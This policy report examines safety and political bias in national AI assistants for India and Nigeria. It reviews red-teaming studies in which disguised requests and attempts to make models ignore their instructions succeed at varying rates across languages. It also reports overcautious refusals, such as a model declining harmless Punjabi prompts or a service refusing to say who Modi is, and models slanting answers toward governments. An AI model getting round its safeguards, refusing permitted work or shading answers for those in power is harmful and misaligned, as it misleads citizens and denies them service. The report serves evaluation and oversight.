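| Model | Developer's country | Harmful answers to 10 plain requests | Harmful answers to 750 disguised requests |
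|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | US | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | US | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | China | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | Thailand | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | South Korea | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | France | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | China | 0 | 61.5% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | France | 2 | 73.6% |

Two models that other developers adapted from Llama3-8B gave harmful answers more often than the original. Typhoon did so about twice as often, and the Nordic model four and a half times as often. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either adapted model. Fine-tuning may have weakened Meta's safety training, or the developers may have started from the version of Llama that Meta released without it. Either way, a ministry can't assume that an adapted model is as safe as the original.

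They conclude that developers of sovereign models have often missed even basic safety standards. This is hard to dispute for the Nordic model, which gave harmful answers to half of the plain requests. The general claim is less secure because all 750 disguised requests came from the same ten requests and used one family of disguises. The results also reflect the unusual robustness of Meta's two models at least as much as the weakness of the others. Larger models were not always safer, as the larger Qwen2 did much worse than the smaller one.

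The study gives no safety results by language, and its published examples of harmful requests are in English. A Thai ministry therefore can't use it to learn whether Typhoon is safer in Thai than in English. N-ATLAS also starts from Llama 3 8B, so Nigeria's ministry should compare the two models' safety in all four languages N-ATLAS supports. Grading would take only a few days per language.

### The joint test by AI safety institutes

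The best official evidence on differences between languages comes from an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government offices. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B performed in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The network ran only part of the test in some languages.

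On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The published results don't show which model received which score. Both models scored within about 10–15% of their English results in every language.

Some gaps are much larger than the averages. Attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, so a ministry serving Kiswahili speakers could greatly reduce the risk just by choosing the right model.

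Some answers passed because the model hadn't understood the question. The Telugu grader marked many answers harmless only because they were irrelevant to the request, and one model replied in English to over 75% of the Telugu prompts. Irrelevant answers can't help a caller in crisis, so a safety score for a language the model handles poorly needs to be reported with a usefulness score.

The exercise is also limited because the testers used older models, ran the test once per language and often had only one native speaker to grade the results. None of the five categories deals specifically with suicide, medical advice, farming or communal violence, which are among the main worries about a national assistant.

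### How far automatic graders agreed with people

A third language model graded the same answers, and people who checked its verdicts disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. The figure for Kiswahili was no more than 5%, so a grader's reliability doesn't depend only on the amount of text available in a language. The checkers could see the automatic verdict before giving their own, which may have inflated the measured agreement.

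Even a low rate of disagreement can be misleading. Japan's institute published a full count for 800 answers from the crime, privacy and intellectual property tests. The automatic grader agreed with people about whether an answer was acceptable in 741 cases, or 93%, but it caught only 52 of the 111 answers that people found unacceptable. Agreement was still high because most of the answers were acceptable.

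The usual reason, across languages, was that an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content. The grader also missed subtler problems. For example, when a user asked about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised avoiding the neighbour and reporting the matter, while the Farsi answer advised talking to the neighbour directly.

In the Japanese count, the grader never marked an answer unacceptable that people thought was fine. An operator could therefore use a grader like this to find some failures with little human effort, but native speakers would still have to read the answers it passes.

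### Indian harms and refused questions

*IndicSafe* covers harms closer to those likely to arise with an Indian assistant, including caste discrimination, religious provocation and false health claims. Its researchers wrote 500 prompts in English, had native speakers translate them into 12 languages, and collected 60,000 answers from ten models. GPT-4o, the automatic grader, labelled 18.7% of the answers unsafe. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 under 3%, compared with 45.5% for Mistral-7B and 49.5% for a small, old version of Qwen. The last two figures are especially relevant to a government that wants a small model because it is cheap to run.

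The study's main finding is that all 12 versions of a prompt got the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. The inconsistency between languages is real, but this figure exaggerates how often a user would notice it, because a single odd label breaks the agreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would get it about 0.84¹² ≈ 12% of the time. Some of the odd labels must also be the grader's mistakes. In a check of 400 answers, it missed harm in 8.25% and wrongly flagged harm in 3.8%.

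*IndicSafe* also measured over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request. Models typically refused 4–9% of harmless prompts, but Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of those in Punjabi. When a national assistant does this, it denies people a public service. A cautious filter might block a farmer's question about how much pesticide to put in a tank, for example, because it concerns poison.

Wrongly refused questions can easily outnumber harmful ones. Suppose an assistant gets 8,000 questions a day, roughly what Kisan e-Mitra handled in late 2025, and one in 200 is harmful. A filter that wrongly blocks 5% of the rest refuses 398 safe questions a day to stop at most 40 harmful ones. That may still be worthwhile if the 40 are about killing someone, but probably not if they are about copying song lyrics. *IndicGuard* reports no wrongful refusals on a standard set of safe but sensitive questions,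 so a filter doesn't have to block this many safe questions. A ministry would also need to know how many harmful questions the same filter lets through.

### Who tests in India and Nigeria

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, with a central hub and projects carried out by universities and companies, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The clearest official safety results for an Indian model come instead from the IT ministry's *Inspect India Evals* (July 2026), which tested Sarvam-M and four other open-weight models on requests for help with things such as Aadhaar forgery, payment fraud, communal violence and deepfakes.

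All five models refused every harmful request in the ministry's multilingual test. But the ministry asked each model only five questions, in a test designed for five languages. A model that gave harmful answers one time in five would still get a perfect score about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In another five-question test, on digital public services, Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 scored 100% and DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 20%. This was the only one of the five differences the ministry checked that was too large to attribute to chance. The ministry calls the results preliminary and recommends at least 50 questions per test. It also reports an overall score of 80% for both Sarvam-M and Gemma 2, but its detailed results give 76.6% and 83.1%.

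The pilot didn't include Sarvam's 30B and 105B models, although they had been out for five months. The pilot is a useful set of tools that the ministry has barely used, and it doesn't show that any Indian model is safe to release.

The debate in India suggests that the gap remains. The title of an October opinion piece in Hindustan Times, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), implies that India still lacks one. The same month, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a shortage of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Some are on the way. In August, AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, an evaluation platform that covers safety and cultural appropriateness, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The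 platform has the same name as the speech test.

India didn't take part in the international exercise, so Canada's institute graded the Telugu answers. Kenya's institute graded the Kiswahili ones. Nigeria didn't take part either, and the exercise covered none of its main indigenous languages. The ministry therefore can't rely on the network's results for Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba, though someone in Nigeria may well be testing models. The ministry could pay a university to test in these languages, provided that Awarri and Meta have no say in what the university publishes.

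### A release test

The test should begin with people who know the local harms. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, reports that experts from several Asian countries first worked out how stereotypes differ between those countries. For a national assistant, that group should include nurses, farm advisers, police fraud officers and people from the communities that get abused. The test should pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

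| Harm | The assistant should not | It should still |
|---|---|---|
| Communal incitement | Write a message urging attacks on a religious group | Tell someone where to find shelter during a riot |
| Caste or ethnic abuse | Produce insults about a community | Help a victim who quotes an insult in a complaint |
| Medical error | Endorse a false cure for a serious illness | Explain where to get a prescribed medicine |
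| Farming error | Give a dangerous pesticide dose | Give the dose on the label |
| Fraud | Write a message posing as a bank or payment service | Help someone who has just shared a PIN |
| Suicide | Encourage it, or miss an indirect mention of it | Help a widow claim support after her husband's suicide |

Native speakers should write these requests, as they do the accuracy questions. In the joint exercise, translation into Malay turned a request to "forge" handwriting into a request to "copy" it, which sounded innocent. People also tend to mention suicide indirectly, in expressions that a translated English list won't contain. Voice assistants should be tested with spoken requests too, because the speech recogniser may mistranscribe a plea for help. Testers should also ring any suicide helpline the assistant recommends to check that somebody answers in the caller's language.

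The native speakers who grade the answers shouldn't see the model's name or the automatic verdict. They need a separate label for nonsense and irrelevant replies, which should never count as safe.

As with accuracy, the ministry should set a fixed threshold in advance and apply it to each language. "Nearly as good as English" is a poor threshold because a model can also do badly in English, which scored worse than several other languages on privacy in the joint exercise. A simple rule helps to set the limit. If a model makes no errors on *n* questions, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. A clean result on 300 questions therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%, while a clean result on five is compatible with an error rate of 45%.

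Testing each of the six harms in the table with 300 harmful requests would take 1,800 requests per language. If two graders each spent two minutes on every answer, grading would take 120 hours in total, plus time for the harmless questions. The ministry could set a limit of zero failures on suicide, incitement or dangerous doses, and of perhaps 2% wrongful refusals on harmless questions. These limits are a matter of judgement, but they should be public.

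The operator should repeat the test after every change to the model, system prompt, filter or speech recogniser, using the whole service as citizens will use it. A shorter version is enough after small changes. Some questions should stay secret, or the developer may end up training the model to pass them. An operator that can produce only an average across languages, or can't name the people who graded the Igbo answers, probably hasn't done the test properly.

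### Delaying a language or limiting it

When the assistant fails safety tests in a language, the ministry can delay its release in that language or offer a restricted service. If Igbo were delayed, its speakers would have to use English, ask a commercial chatbot that may be no safer in Igbo, or go without, while still paying taxes for a service that other people can use. But an official assistant carries the government's authority, so people may follow bad advice from it that they would question elsewhere.

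An assistant that fails safety tests in one language can be limited to a keypad menu in that language. The caller picks fees, forms or payments and hears an answer that native speakers have already checked, and anything else goes to a person. Blocking dangerous subjects instead would require the assistant to recognise them in the language it has just failed in. The menu loses most of the benefit of a conversation, but fees and forms are a large part of what people need, and open conversation can wait until the assistant passes in that language. The Telugu section of the joint exercise makes a similar point about models that nobody has tested rigorously in Telugu: the safest reply to most prompts would be that they don't understand the language.

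If the assistant fails testing in a language only because it refuses too many questions, it could open in that language sooner, provided staff are available to answer the questions it declines. If it fails on suicide or medical advice, speakers of that language should stay on the recorded menu. In both cases, the date of the next test needs to be published. Otherwise a ministry can count Igbo, for example, as a language it serves while leaving its speakers with a recorded menu for years.

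## Finding where government preferences enter the answers

A safety test that checks whether an assistant will help someone start a riot doesn't show whether it softens its criticism of a government that failed to stop one. A flattering answer looks the same whether a minister asked for it, an engineer thought it patriotic or the model learned it from state newspapers, but each cause needs a different fix. Government preferences can enter an answer by seven routes.

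| Route | Who can act | Trace it leaves | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | State media; the developer who picks the text | Answers differ by language | Ask in two languages; search public training sets for official text |
| Base model | Its original developer | Another country's official positions | Compare it with models from other countries |
| Fine-tuning | The company that adapts the model | A slant that remains with no system prompt | Compare the model before and after |
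| System prompt | A few of the operator's staff | The same framing on many subjects | Run an open model with and without the prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever picks the library | Sources all from one side | Count the publishers cited |
| Filters | The operator | Stock refusals, or answers that vanish | Reword the question; run the model without the filter |
| Law, contracts and ownership | Ministers, regulators, large customers | Often nothing in the answer | Compare dated answers; ask for correspondence |

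### Training data

A government that controls its country's newspapers can influence a model without contacting the developer. The best evidence is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper in Nature that combines six studies. Five of them concern China, where the researchers could trace official text. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

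The first study searched CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages, for text from the official articles. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the official wording. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one, or by 12 to one in a fairer comparison that also counts copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites.

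Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers took 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from the official articles and gave several models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the general Chinese web. The official text was probably in their training data.

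The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model whose original training data included very little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Other articles from state-controlled newspapers had a weaker effect, and general web text had the weakest. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

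One of Nature's reviewers objected that commercial developers don't train on concentrated propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism, partly because text used late in training has more influence. But the experiment is quite close to what a ministry does when it adapts an open model that has had little training in a local language. The cleanest text in that language may well be official. *PMIndia* (Haddow and Kirefu, 2020), a collection of matched sentences in English and 13 Indian languages, comes from the prime minister's website. A few thousand government press releases would match the amount of text used in the experiment.

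The fourth study tested commercial models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants couldn't tell which language each question had been asked in. The research assistants found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. On subjects other than China the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When an AI model judged the answers instead, larger models showed a larger shift, with 84.0% for GPT-4o compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, so the effect doesn't depend on researchers' wording.

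The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. This result is a correlation, and countries that control their press differ from others in many ways. They may have less text online, which could make a model's answers blander and therefore more favourable. But blandness should also have made answers about the United States more favourable, and the researchers didn't find that.

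India, represented by Hindi, was one of the 37 countries and fell in the lowest of five categories for press freedom. The study included no Nigerian language, and couldn't easily have done so, because Nigeria's official language is English, which served as the baseline. Researchers could still compare answers in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba with answers in English. But much of Nigeria's political journalism is in English, so official influence on that journalism could affect both sides of the comparison and go unnoticed.

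Many Indians would also dispute that English answers about India are neutral. Organiser's *The AI Bias Against India* (2025), an article in a Hindu nationalist weekly, argues that models trained on mostly Western text put international criticism ahead of local perspectives. The Nature paper partly supports this argument, since it shows that answers depend on the text available in each language. The link with press freedom mostly held when Waight and colleagues used Spanish or Chinese as the baseline instead of English. Still, a gap between Hindi and English answers doesn't show which is more accurate, so somebody has to check both against the facts.

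Most of the audits used models that are now old, because the researchers collected the answers between November 2023 and early 2025. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, has since led a rerun on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models had memorised far more of the official phrases. The correlation measures the consistency of the pattern, not its size, so a ministry would need its own test to find out how far answers in Hindi lean.

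Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintentional. They worry that governments will now publish text to shape models, which would be cheap for any state that already runs newspapers and doesn't charge people to read them.

### Leanings inherited from a base model

Adapting a foreign model can bring in a foreign government's preferences. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions. In the rerun, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of the nine models, in both English and Chinese. A test that only compared a model's answers across languages could miss much of this leaning, because it appears in both.

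The Indian companies Yotta and Krutrim built very different services from DeepSeek's models. In early 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked both services political questions. It also tested the original models on other companies' servers, to separate what DeepSeek had built in from what the Indian companies had added.

Yotta advertised myShakti as India's first "sovereign" generative AI bot, but seems to have left the underlying model unchanged. The bot described China's human rights record in Xinjiang as "one of significant achievement and progress". When asked who owns Demchok, a disputed area on the India-China border, it sometimes gave China's official position and sometimes placed Demchok in India. It also listed criticisms of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in full.

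Krutrim's version of DeepSeek answered the questions about China in detail and described the border as disputed. But it refused even to say who Modi is, replying, "I'm sorry, but I do not have a fully formed response." The original model answered such questions, so the refusals almost certainly came from Krutrim. China Media Project thinks the company adapted the model itself, but the stock phrase makes a filter seem at least as likely. Krutrim's own model, V2, answered a question about India's falling press freedom that its DeepSeek version refused, so the company wasn't applying the same policy to both models.

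Krutrim's reasons are harder to establish. China Media Project suggests that a March 2024 advisory from India's IT ministry probably applied to Krutrim because it belongs to Ola, a large ride-hailing group. But according to Mondaq, the ministry sent the revised advisory to eight platforms, which did not include Ola or Krutrim. Krutrim may have acted as a precaution, though nobody had threatened it, or its engineers may have blocked sensitive names in a hurry to launch. There is no evidence that the government ordered it. The researchers asked each question only twice, which is enough to find a blanket refusal but not a subtle slant.

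A department that chose DeepSeek's model on Token Factory, the Sarvam service described in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), could get answers that reflect China's view of the Indian border, even though the supplier and computers are Indian. Testers should therefore ask the assistant about the base model's home country as well as their own, including questions about borders, wars and the names of disputed places.

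### Fine-tuning

The company that adapts a model can remove a leaning the model inherited or add a new one. Perplexity, an American AI company, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025 so that it would answer questions the Chinese government censors. A developer could also use fine-tuning to favour a government, by writing examples in which the assistant praises a government scheme or by telling the people who rate its answers to mark down criticism of ministers.

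Few people outside the company would see those examples, and even an auditor with access to the data might miss them. N-ATLAS was trained on about 918,000 examples. If 500 of them favoured the government, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have about a 42% chance of finding even one. Searching the data for the names of leaders, parties and programmes would work much better. Awarri says some of its data had government approval. That approval may have concerned only privacy or copyright, but the ministry could say what it checked for.

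Researchers can run a first test without the training data if both the base model and the fine-tuned version are public. A university could give N-ATLAS and plain Llama 3 8B the same political questions with no system prompt and have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Some differences will come from N-ATLAS's better Hausa, so the questions should cover both the present government and earlier ones to help distinguish this from political slant. If N-ATLAS is more favourable than Llama only towards the present government, its better Hausa is unlikely to be the reason.

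### The Indus system prompt

In February 2026 a pseudonymous author published what appeared to be the system prompt of Indus, Sarvam's chat app. The instructions included "Be proud of India" and a rule to lead with the findings of Indian courts on contested matters.

The rule could affect many answers, but there is little evidence of its effects. The author asked only a few questions, and the answers still mentioned the disputed characterisations, so the instructions didn't stop Indus from reporting that critics exist, though they may have changed what it put first. The order matters more in a spoken answer than on a screen, because a caller who hangs up after the court's finding never hears about the dispute. Sarvam can also rewrite a system prompt in minutes, so the published text may no longer be in use.

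There is also no evidence that an official asked for either line. Sarvam had its own reasons to write them. When the government picked it to build a national model, Sarvam called the work a crucial step towards "Atmanirbhar Bharat", or self-reliant India, and a company that promotes itself this way might well put national pride in its prompt. "Be proud of India" also differs from "be proud of the government", but the instruction is so vague that it is unclear how far a model will apply it. It might affect something minor, such as an answer about the moon landing, or something important, such as an answer about malnutrition figures.

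A tester could measure this fairly cheaply, since Sarvam has released the weights of its 30B and 105B models. They would run the 105B model on the same 100 questions three times, once with the published prompt, once with the two disputed lines removed, and once with no prompt. Comparing the first two sets of answers would show what those lines do. The result would apply to Indus only if the app uses the same model and prompt, which Sarvam could confirm.

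The results would matter inside government too. Maharashtra's officials can use Indus to research policies and summarise schemes, according to Open Magazine. If their version has similar instructions, its framing could end up in official notes.

Publishing the prompt is the obvious remedy. Operators who object that this helps people get round their safeguards can keep the safety instructions private and publish the political ones. xAI, the American company behind the chatbot Grok, began publishing its prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. The operator of a national assistant should do at least as much and keep every old version with its date, because someone could change the prompt for the month before an election and then change it back.

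### When a national default protects the government

There is a reasonable case for the rule about courts. An assistant has to begin its answer somewhere, and a court, unlike a chatbot's developer, hears both sides, gives its reasons and is open to appeal. Ramakrishnan, a supporter of sovereign AI, argues in Shaastra that India needs it partly so that its assistants start from Indian thought and society instead of translating a foreign outlook. By that standard, an American newspaper's view of an Indian riot would be an odd default starting point for an Indian assistant.

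Courts also rule against governments. In February 2024 India's Supreme Court struck down electoral bonds, a scheme for anonymous political donations that Modi's government had introduced. If Indus leads with that ruling when someone asks about the scheme, the rule works as its defenders claim. If it gives the government's reasons first and mentions the ruling later, the rule protects people in office. A tester can pair 20 or 30 questions with court rulings, half of which helped the government and half of which hurt it.

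The rule can also mislead when an assistant follows it faithfully, because courts answer narrow questions. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld an investigation that had found no prosecutable evidence against Modi over the 2002 riots in Gujarat, where he was chief minister. That is important and belongs near the start of any answer, but someone who asks whether the state government did enough to stop the violence is asking about more than criminal liability. The assistant should report the ruling and make clear which questions it left open.

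Many accusations never reach a court, or wait there for years. If the assistant treats "no court has found this" as "this is unproven", it will favour whoever can delay an investigation, usually the government. It should instead say that no court has ruled, then report what auditors, journalists and the accused have said. It should also attribute official designations to the body that made them. A ministry's ban on an organisation has legal force, but it is still the ministry's decision.

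National conventions are easier to defend when they outlast governments. An Indian assistant can start from India's official border, provided it adds that China disputes it, because an Indian government of any party would claim much the same line. One way to check any default is to ask whether the people who wrote it would still want it if their opponents won the next election. A rule to lead with court findings probably passes, but a rule to lead with a ministry's figures passes only if independent auditors can correct them.

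### Retrieved documents

Whoever chooses the assistant's document library can influence its answers without changing the model. A library of only official documents works for questions about fees and forms, but it may lack audit reports or court judgments that criticise a programme.

Letting the assistant search the whole web exposes it to foreign governments' propaganda. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, warning that foreign state-backed outlets imitate real media and optimise their pages for search engines. An assistant that relies on the top search results could then present a foreign government's claims as its own.

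Kapoor (2025), in *Unfiltered with Grok*, interviewed Grok about Indian politics and found it unusually critical of Modi's government. Most of its answers drew on media reports and posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, and some were wrong. Grok said communal violence was 7% lower than in 2017, but it had actually risen. It also gave India's press-freedom rank correctly as 159th in one answer and as 150th in another. Criticism of the government isn't evidence of accuracy, and a ministry that used social media posts instead of official documents would only replace one slant with another.

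This route is one of the easiest to audit if the assistant names its sources. A tester can ask 100 questions about how well public programmes work and count how many answers cite only the responsible ministry. If the source list is available, the tester can also check whether it includes documents such as the national auditor's latest report on the programme. Without citations, the tester has to rely on questions for which the ministry and the auditor give different figures.

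### Filters

A filter can leave an obvious trace. According to Counterview's *DeepSeek censors uncomfortable on China, but why's Gemini so touchy on India?* (2025), when users asked DeepSeek's app what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, it reportedly began to describe a military crackdown, then erased the text and displayed a message that it wasn't sure how to approach the question. The model had begun to answer, so something outside it seems to have removed the text. Open weights help here because people can run the same model elsewhere without the app's filter.

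Filtering is harder for users to detect in a voice assistant. If the filter runs before the speech synthesiser starts, the caller hears only the replacement and can't tell that there was another answer. The operator should keep both versions in its records.

Testers can start by asking basic factual questions about 50 politicians, such as when each was born, what offices they have held and whether any court has convicted them, then compare refusals between the ruling party and the opposition. This would catch Krutrim's refusal to say who Modi is. Testers can then misspell the names or describe each politician without naming them. If the refusals stop, the filter is probably matching words.

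In a general chat app, refusing to discuss any politician mostly helps people in office, who have decisions to answer for and can publicise their successes in other ways. An operator may argue that the refusal is neutral because it blocks praise as well as criticism. The same refusal is sensible for a service bot that handles forms.

### Law

The strongest legal pressure is in China. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, generative AI services open to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites the subversion of state power. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Developers need another 500 questions that it should answer, covering subjects such as China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than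 5% of these. A developer therefore can't comply by blocking politics altogether, because the model has to discuss the political system acceptably. The standard also covers training data, so it affects several of the other routes by which government preferences enter the answers.

India's pressure has been looser and harder to trace. In February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Modi was a fascist. It replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", but gave no similar answer about Donald Trump or Volodymyr Zelensky, according to the South China Morning Post. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a minister threatened the company, and on 1 March the IT ministry told platforms to get explicit permission before releasing untested or unreliable models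 and to report back within 15 days. The ministry also told platforms not to allow "bias or discrimination" or threats to the integrity of elections, according to Lexplosion, a legal compliance firm.

After protests from startups, the ministry revised the advisory on 15 March. Ajay Banerjee of The Tribune reported that it now asked for labels on unreliable models, while according to Mondaq, the eight large platforms still needed approval. *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI* describes the original advisory as non-binding, but a company with hundreds of millions of Indian users may not want to risk ignoring one.

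The ministry did not define "bias". The screenshots gave it a fair complaint if the word means treating Modi differently from Trump, but if it also covers reporting that experts have criticised the prime minister, the advisory protects him. One expert in Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* said that people who ask whether someone is a fascist expect the chatbot to share their own moral compass, so they may call its answer biased only because they disagree with it. Without a definition, a cautious company has a reason to avoid the subject. A year later, Counterview was still calling Gemini "touchy on India".

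India's takedown rules have more force. The IT Rules of 2021 ban online content that threatens the country's unity, integrity or sovereignty, and "patently false" information meant to mislead. In February 2026 the government gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content after an official order. The courts have set some limits. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment that would have let a government unit label reports about the government's own business as fake.

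These rules suit posts much better than chatbots. An official can order a platform to delete one post, but a model may later make the same claim in different words. To comply reliably, the operator would have to block the whole subject, which would probably remove accurate answers too. It isn't clear how far rules written for platforms that carry other people's posts apply to a company whose own model writes the text. An operator that receives such an order should record the exact request and the filter it added, so that others can check whether the filter went further than the order.

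A democracy can apply pressure through its purchases, as the United States does. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. The order doesn't apply to models that companies sell only to private customers, and a supplier can meet part of it by disclosing its system prompt. It differs from China's approach in both respects. But a government takes a side when it defines neutrality by naming its opponents' ideas, and a supplier that risks losing a contract will probably adjust its model. Since few companies want to maintain two versions, the public may get the adjusted one too.

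| | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Binding rules for AI services | Non-binding advisories; binding takedown rules | Conditions on federal purchases |
| Who must comply | Services open to the public | Mainly large platforms | Suppliers to federal agencies |
| Standard | "Core socialist values" | No "bias"; no unlawful content | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" |
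| What a company risks | Being unable to operate | Legal liability for content | Losing the contract |

Nigeria's government suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. There is no evidence of similar pressure over GovGuide, but Meta, whose models GovGuide uses, also needs the government's goodwill to run WhatsApp and Facebook in Nigeria.

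### Contracts and ownership

A supplier may soften its assistant's answers without being ordered to. The state owns a small stake in Sarvam, and the company also wants the government's business. In an interview with Business Today (2026), Sarvam founder Vivek Raghavan argued that the government should be an early customer for domestic AI. This gives Sarvam's staff a reason to avoid embarrassing a minister, though it is ordinary for a founder to want government customers and is no sign that the answers are slanted.

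Self-censorship of this kind leaves no letter or instruction for an auditor to find, so the best available test is to compare answers about customers with answers about similar bodies that aren't customers. A tester could ask Indus about corruption, floods and school results in Maharashtra and in several states that buy nothing from Sarvam, then check the answers against the same national statistics. A single favourable answer about Maharashtra would be weak evidence, but a consistent difference that began after the contract would need an explanation.

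The contract should make explicit requests easier to find by requiring officials to put any request to change an answer in writing, and the operator to publish it after a fixed delay, say 30 days. Many requests will be harmless, such as correcting an old fee, and publication might discourage officials from making these useful corrections. The operator could therefore publish routine requests as a monthly count and political ones in full.

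### Tracing one answer

Suppose a Hindi-speaking user asks a national assistant why a housing scheme missed her village, and it replies that the scheme has been a great success. An outsider who wants to know where that answer came from could work through the routes in this order:

1. Ask the question 20 times in new conversations and save every answer with its date. Chatbots have some randomness built in, as experts told Scroll.in, so one answer proves little.
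2. Ask in English and in another Indian language. If only the Hindi answers are rosy, suspect the training data, or a filter or document library that differs by language.
3. Reword the question and leave out the scheme's official name. If a stock reply disappears, suspect a filter.
4. Check the sources. If every one comes from the housing ministry, the library may explain the whole problem.
5. If the weights are public, run the model with no system prompt, documents or filters. If the rosy answer remains, compare the model with the base model it came from, where there is one.
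6. If the rosy answer has gone, add back the prompt, documents and filters one at a time until it returns.
7. Ask the operator what changed in that layer, when, and who requested it.

Steps 5 and 6 need more than one question. A tester might use 100 and, for each, show people both answers without saying which version produced them, then ask which is more favourable to the government. If a layer has no effect, people should choose the version that includes it about 50 times, and usually between 40 and 60. A result of 57 is therefore no reason to accuse anyone, but chance would be very unlikely to produce 75.

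With a rented model, outsiders can do only the first four steps and must ask the operator for the rest. Even with open weights, the tests can show which layer someone changed, but not why. Krutrim's refusals are the clearest example. A few questions were enough to trace them to the company, but nobody outside it has shown who decided to add them.

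## Setting the assistant's values and testing for political bias

Tests can show that an assistant leans towards the government, but not how it should have answered. A ministry has to decide that. If it doesn't, whoever trained the base model or wrote the system prompt has already decided for it. The decision makes no difference to most questions, such as how much a passport costs, but it matters for questions where citizens disagree about what is right.

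Suppose a mother asks an Indian assistant whether it is fair that a government college turned down her daughter and gave the place to a student from a lower caste with lower marks. India's reservation system sets aside college places and government jobs for castes and tribes that other Indians long excluded and, since 2019, for poorer people outside those groups. A Nigerian assistant would receive similar complaints about federal secondary schools, where children from some states can get in with lower marks than children from others.

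### Whose values the assistant could follow

The elected government has a good claim to set the assistant's values. Voters chose it and can remove it, which isn't true of the engineers at Sarvam or Meta. Civil servants already explain government policy without adding their own opinions, and an assistant could do the same. But people who voted for the opposition also pay for the assistant through their taxes, and the standard of fairness it follows could change after every election. During a campaign, it would in effect promote the governing party to millions of people.

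A constitution lasts longer and protects people who lose elections. India's constitution bans untouchability and allows special help for disadvantaged groups, so an assistant that followed it could take a definite position on caste. But it would mostly tell the mother what is lawful, and she asked what is fair. Judges also disagree, and in 2022 India's Supreme Court upheld the newer quota for poorer people by three votes to two.

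Minorities have some reason to distrust both governments and courts, because majorities elect governments and influence who becomes a judge. A community also knows best which words insult it and which customs it regards as religious duties. India already lets religious groups follow their own family law on many matters. But an assistant that adapted to caste in the same way would have to guess a user's caste from her surname or accent, and might then tell her neighbour something different. Somebody would also have to choose who speaks for each community, and might leave out its women and dissenters.

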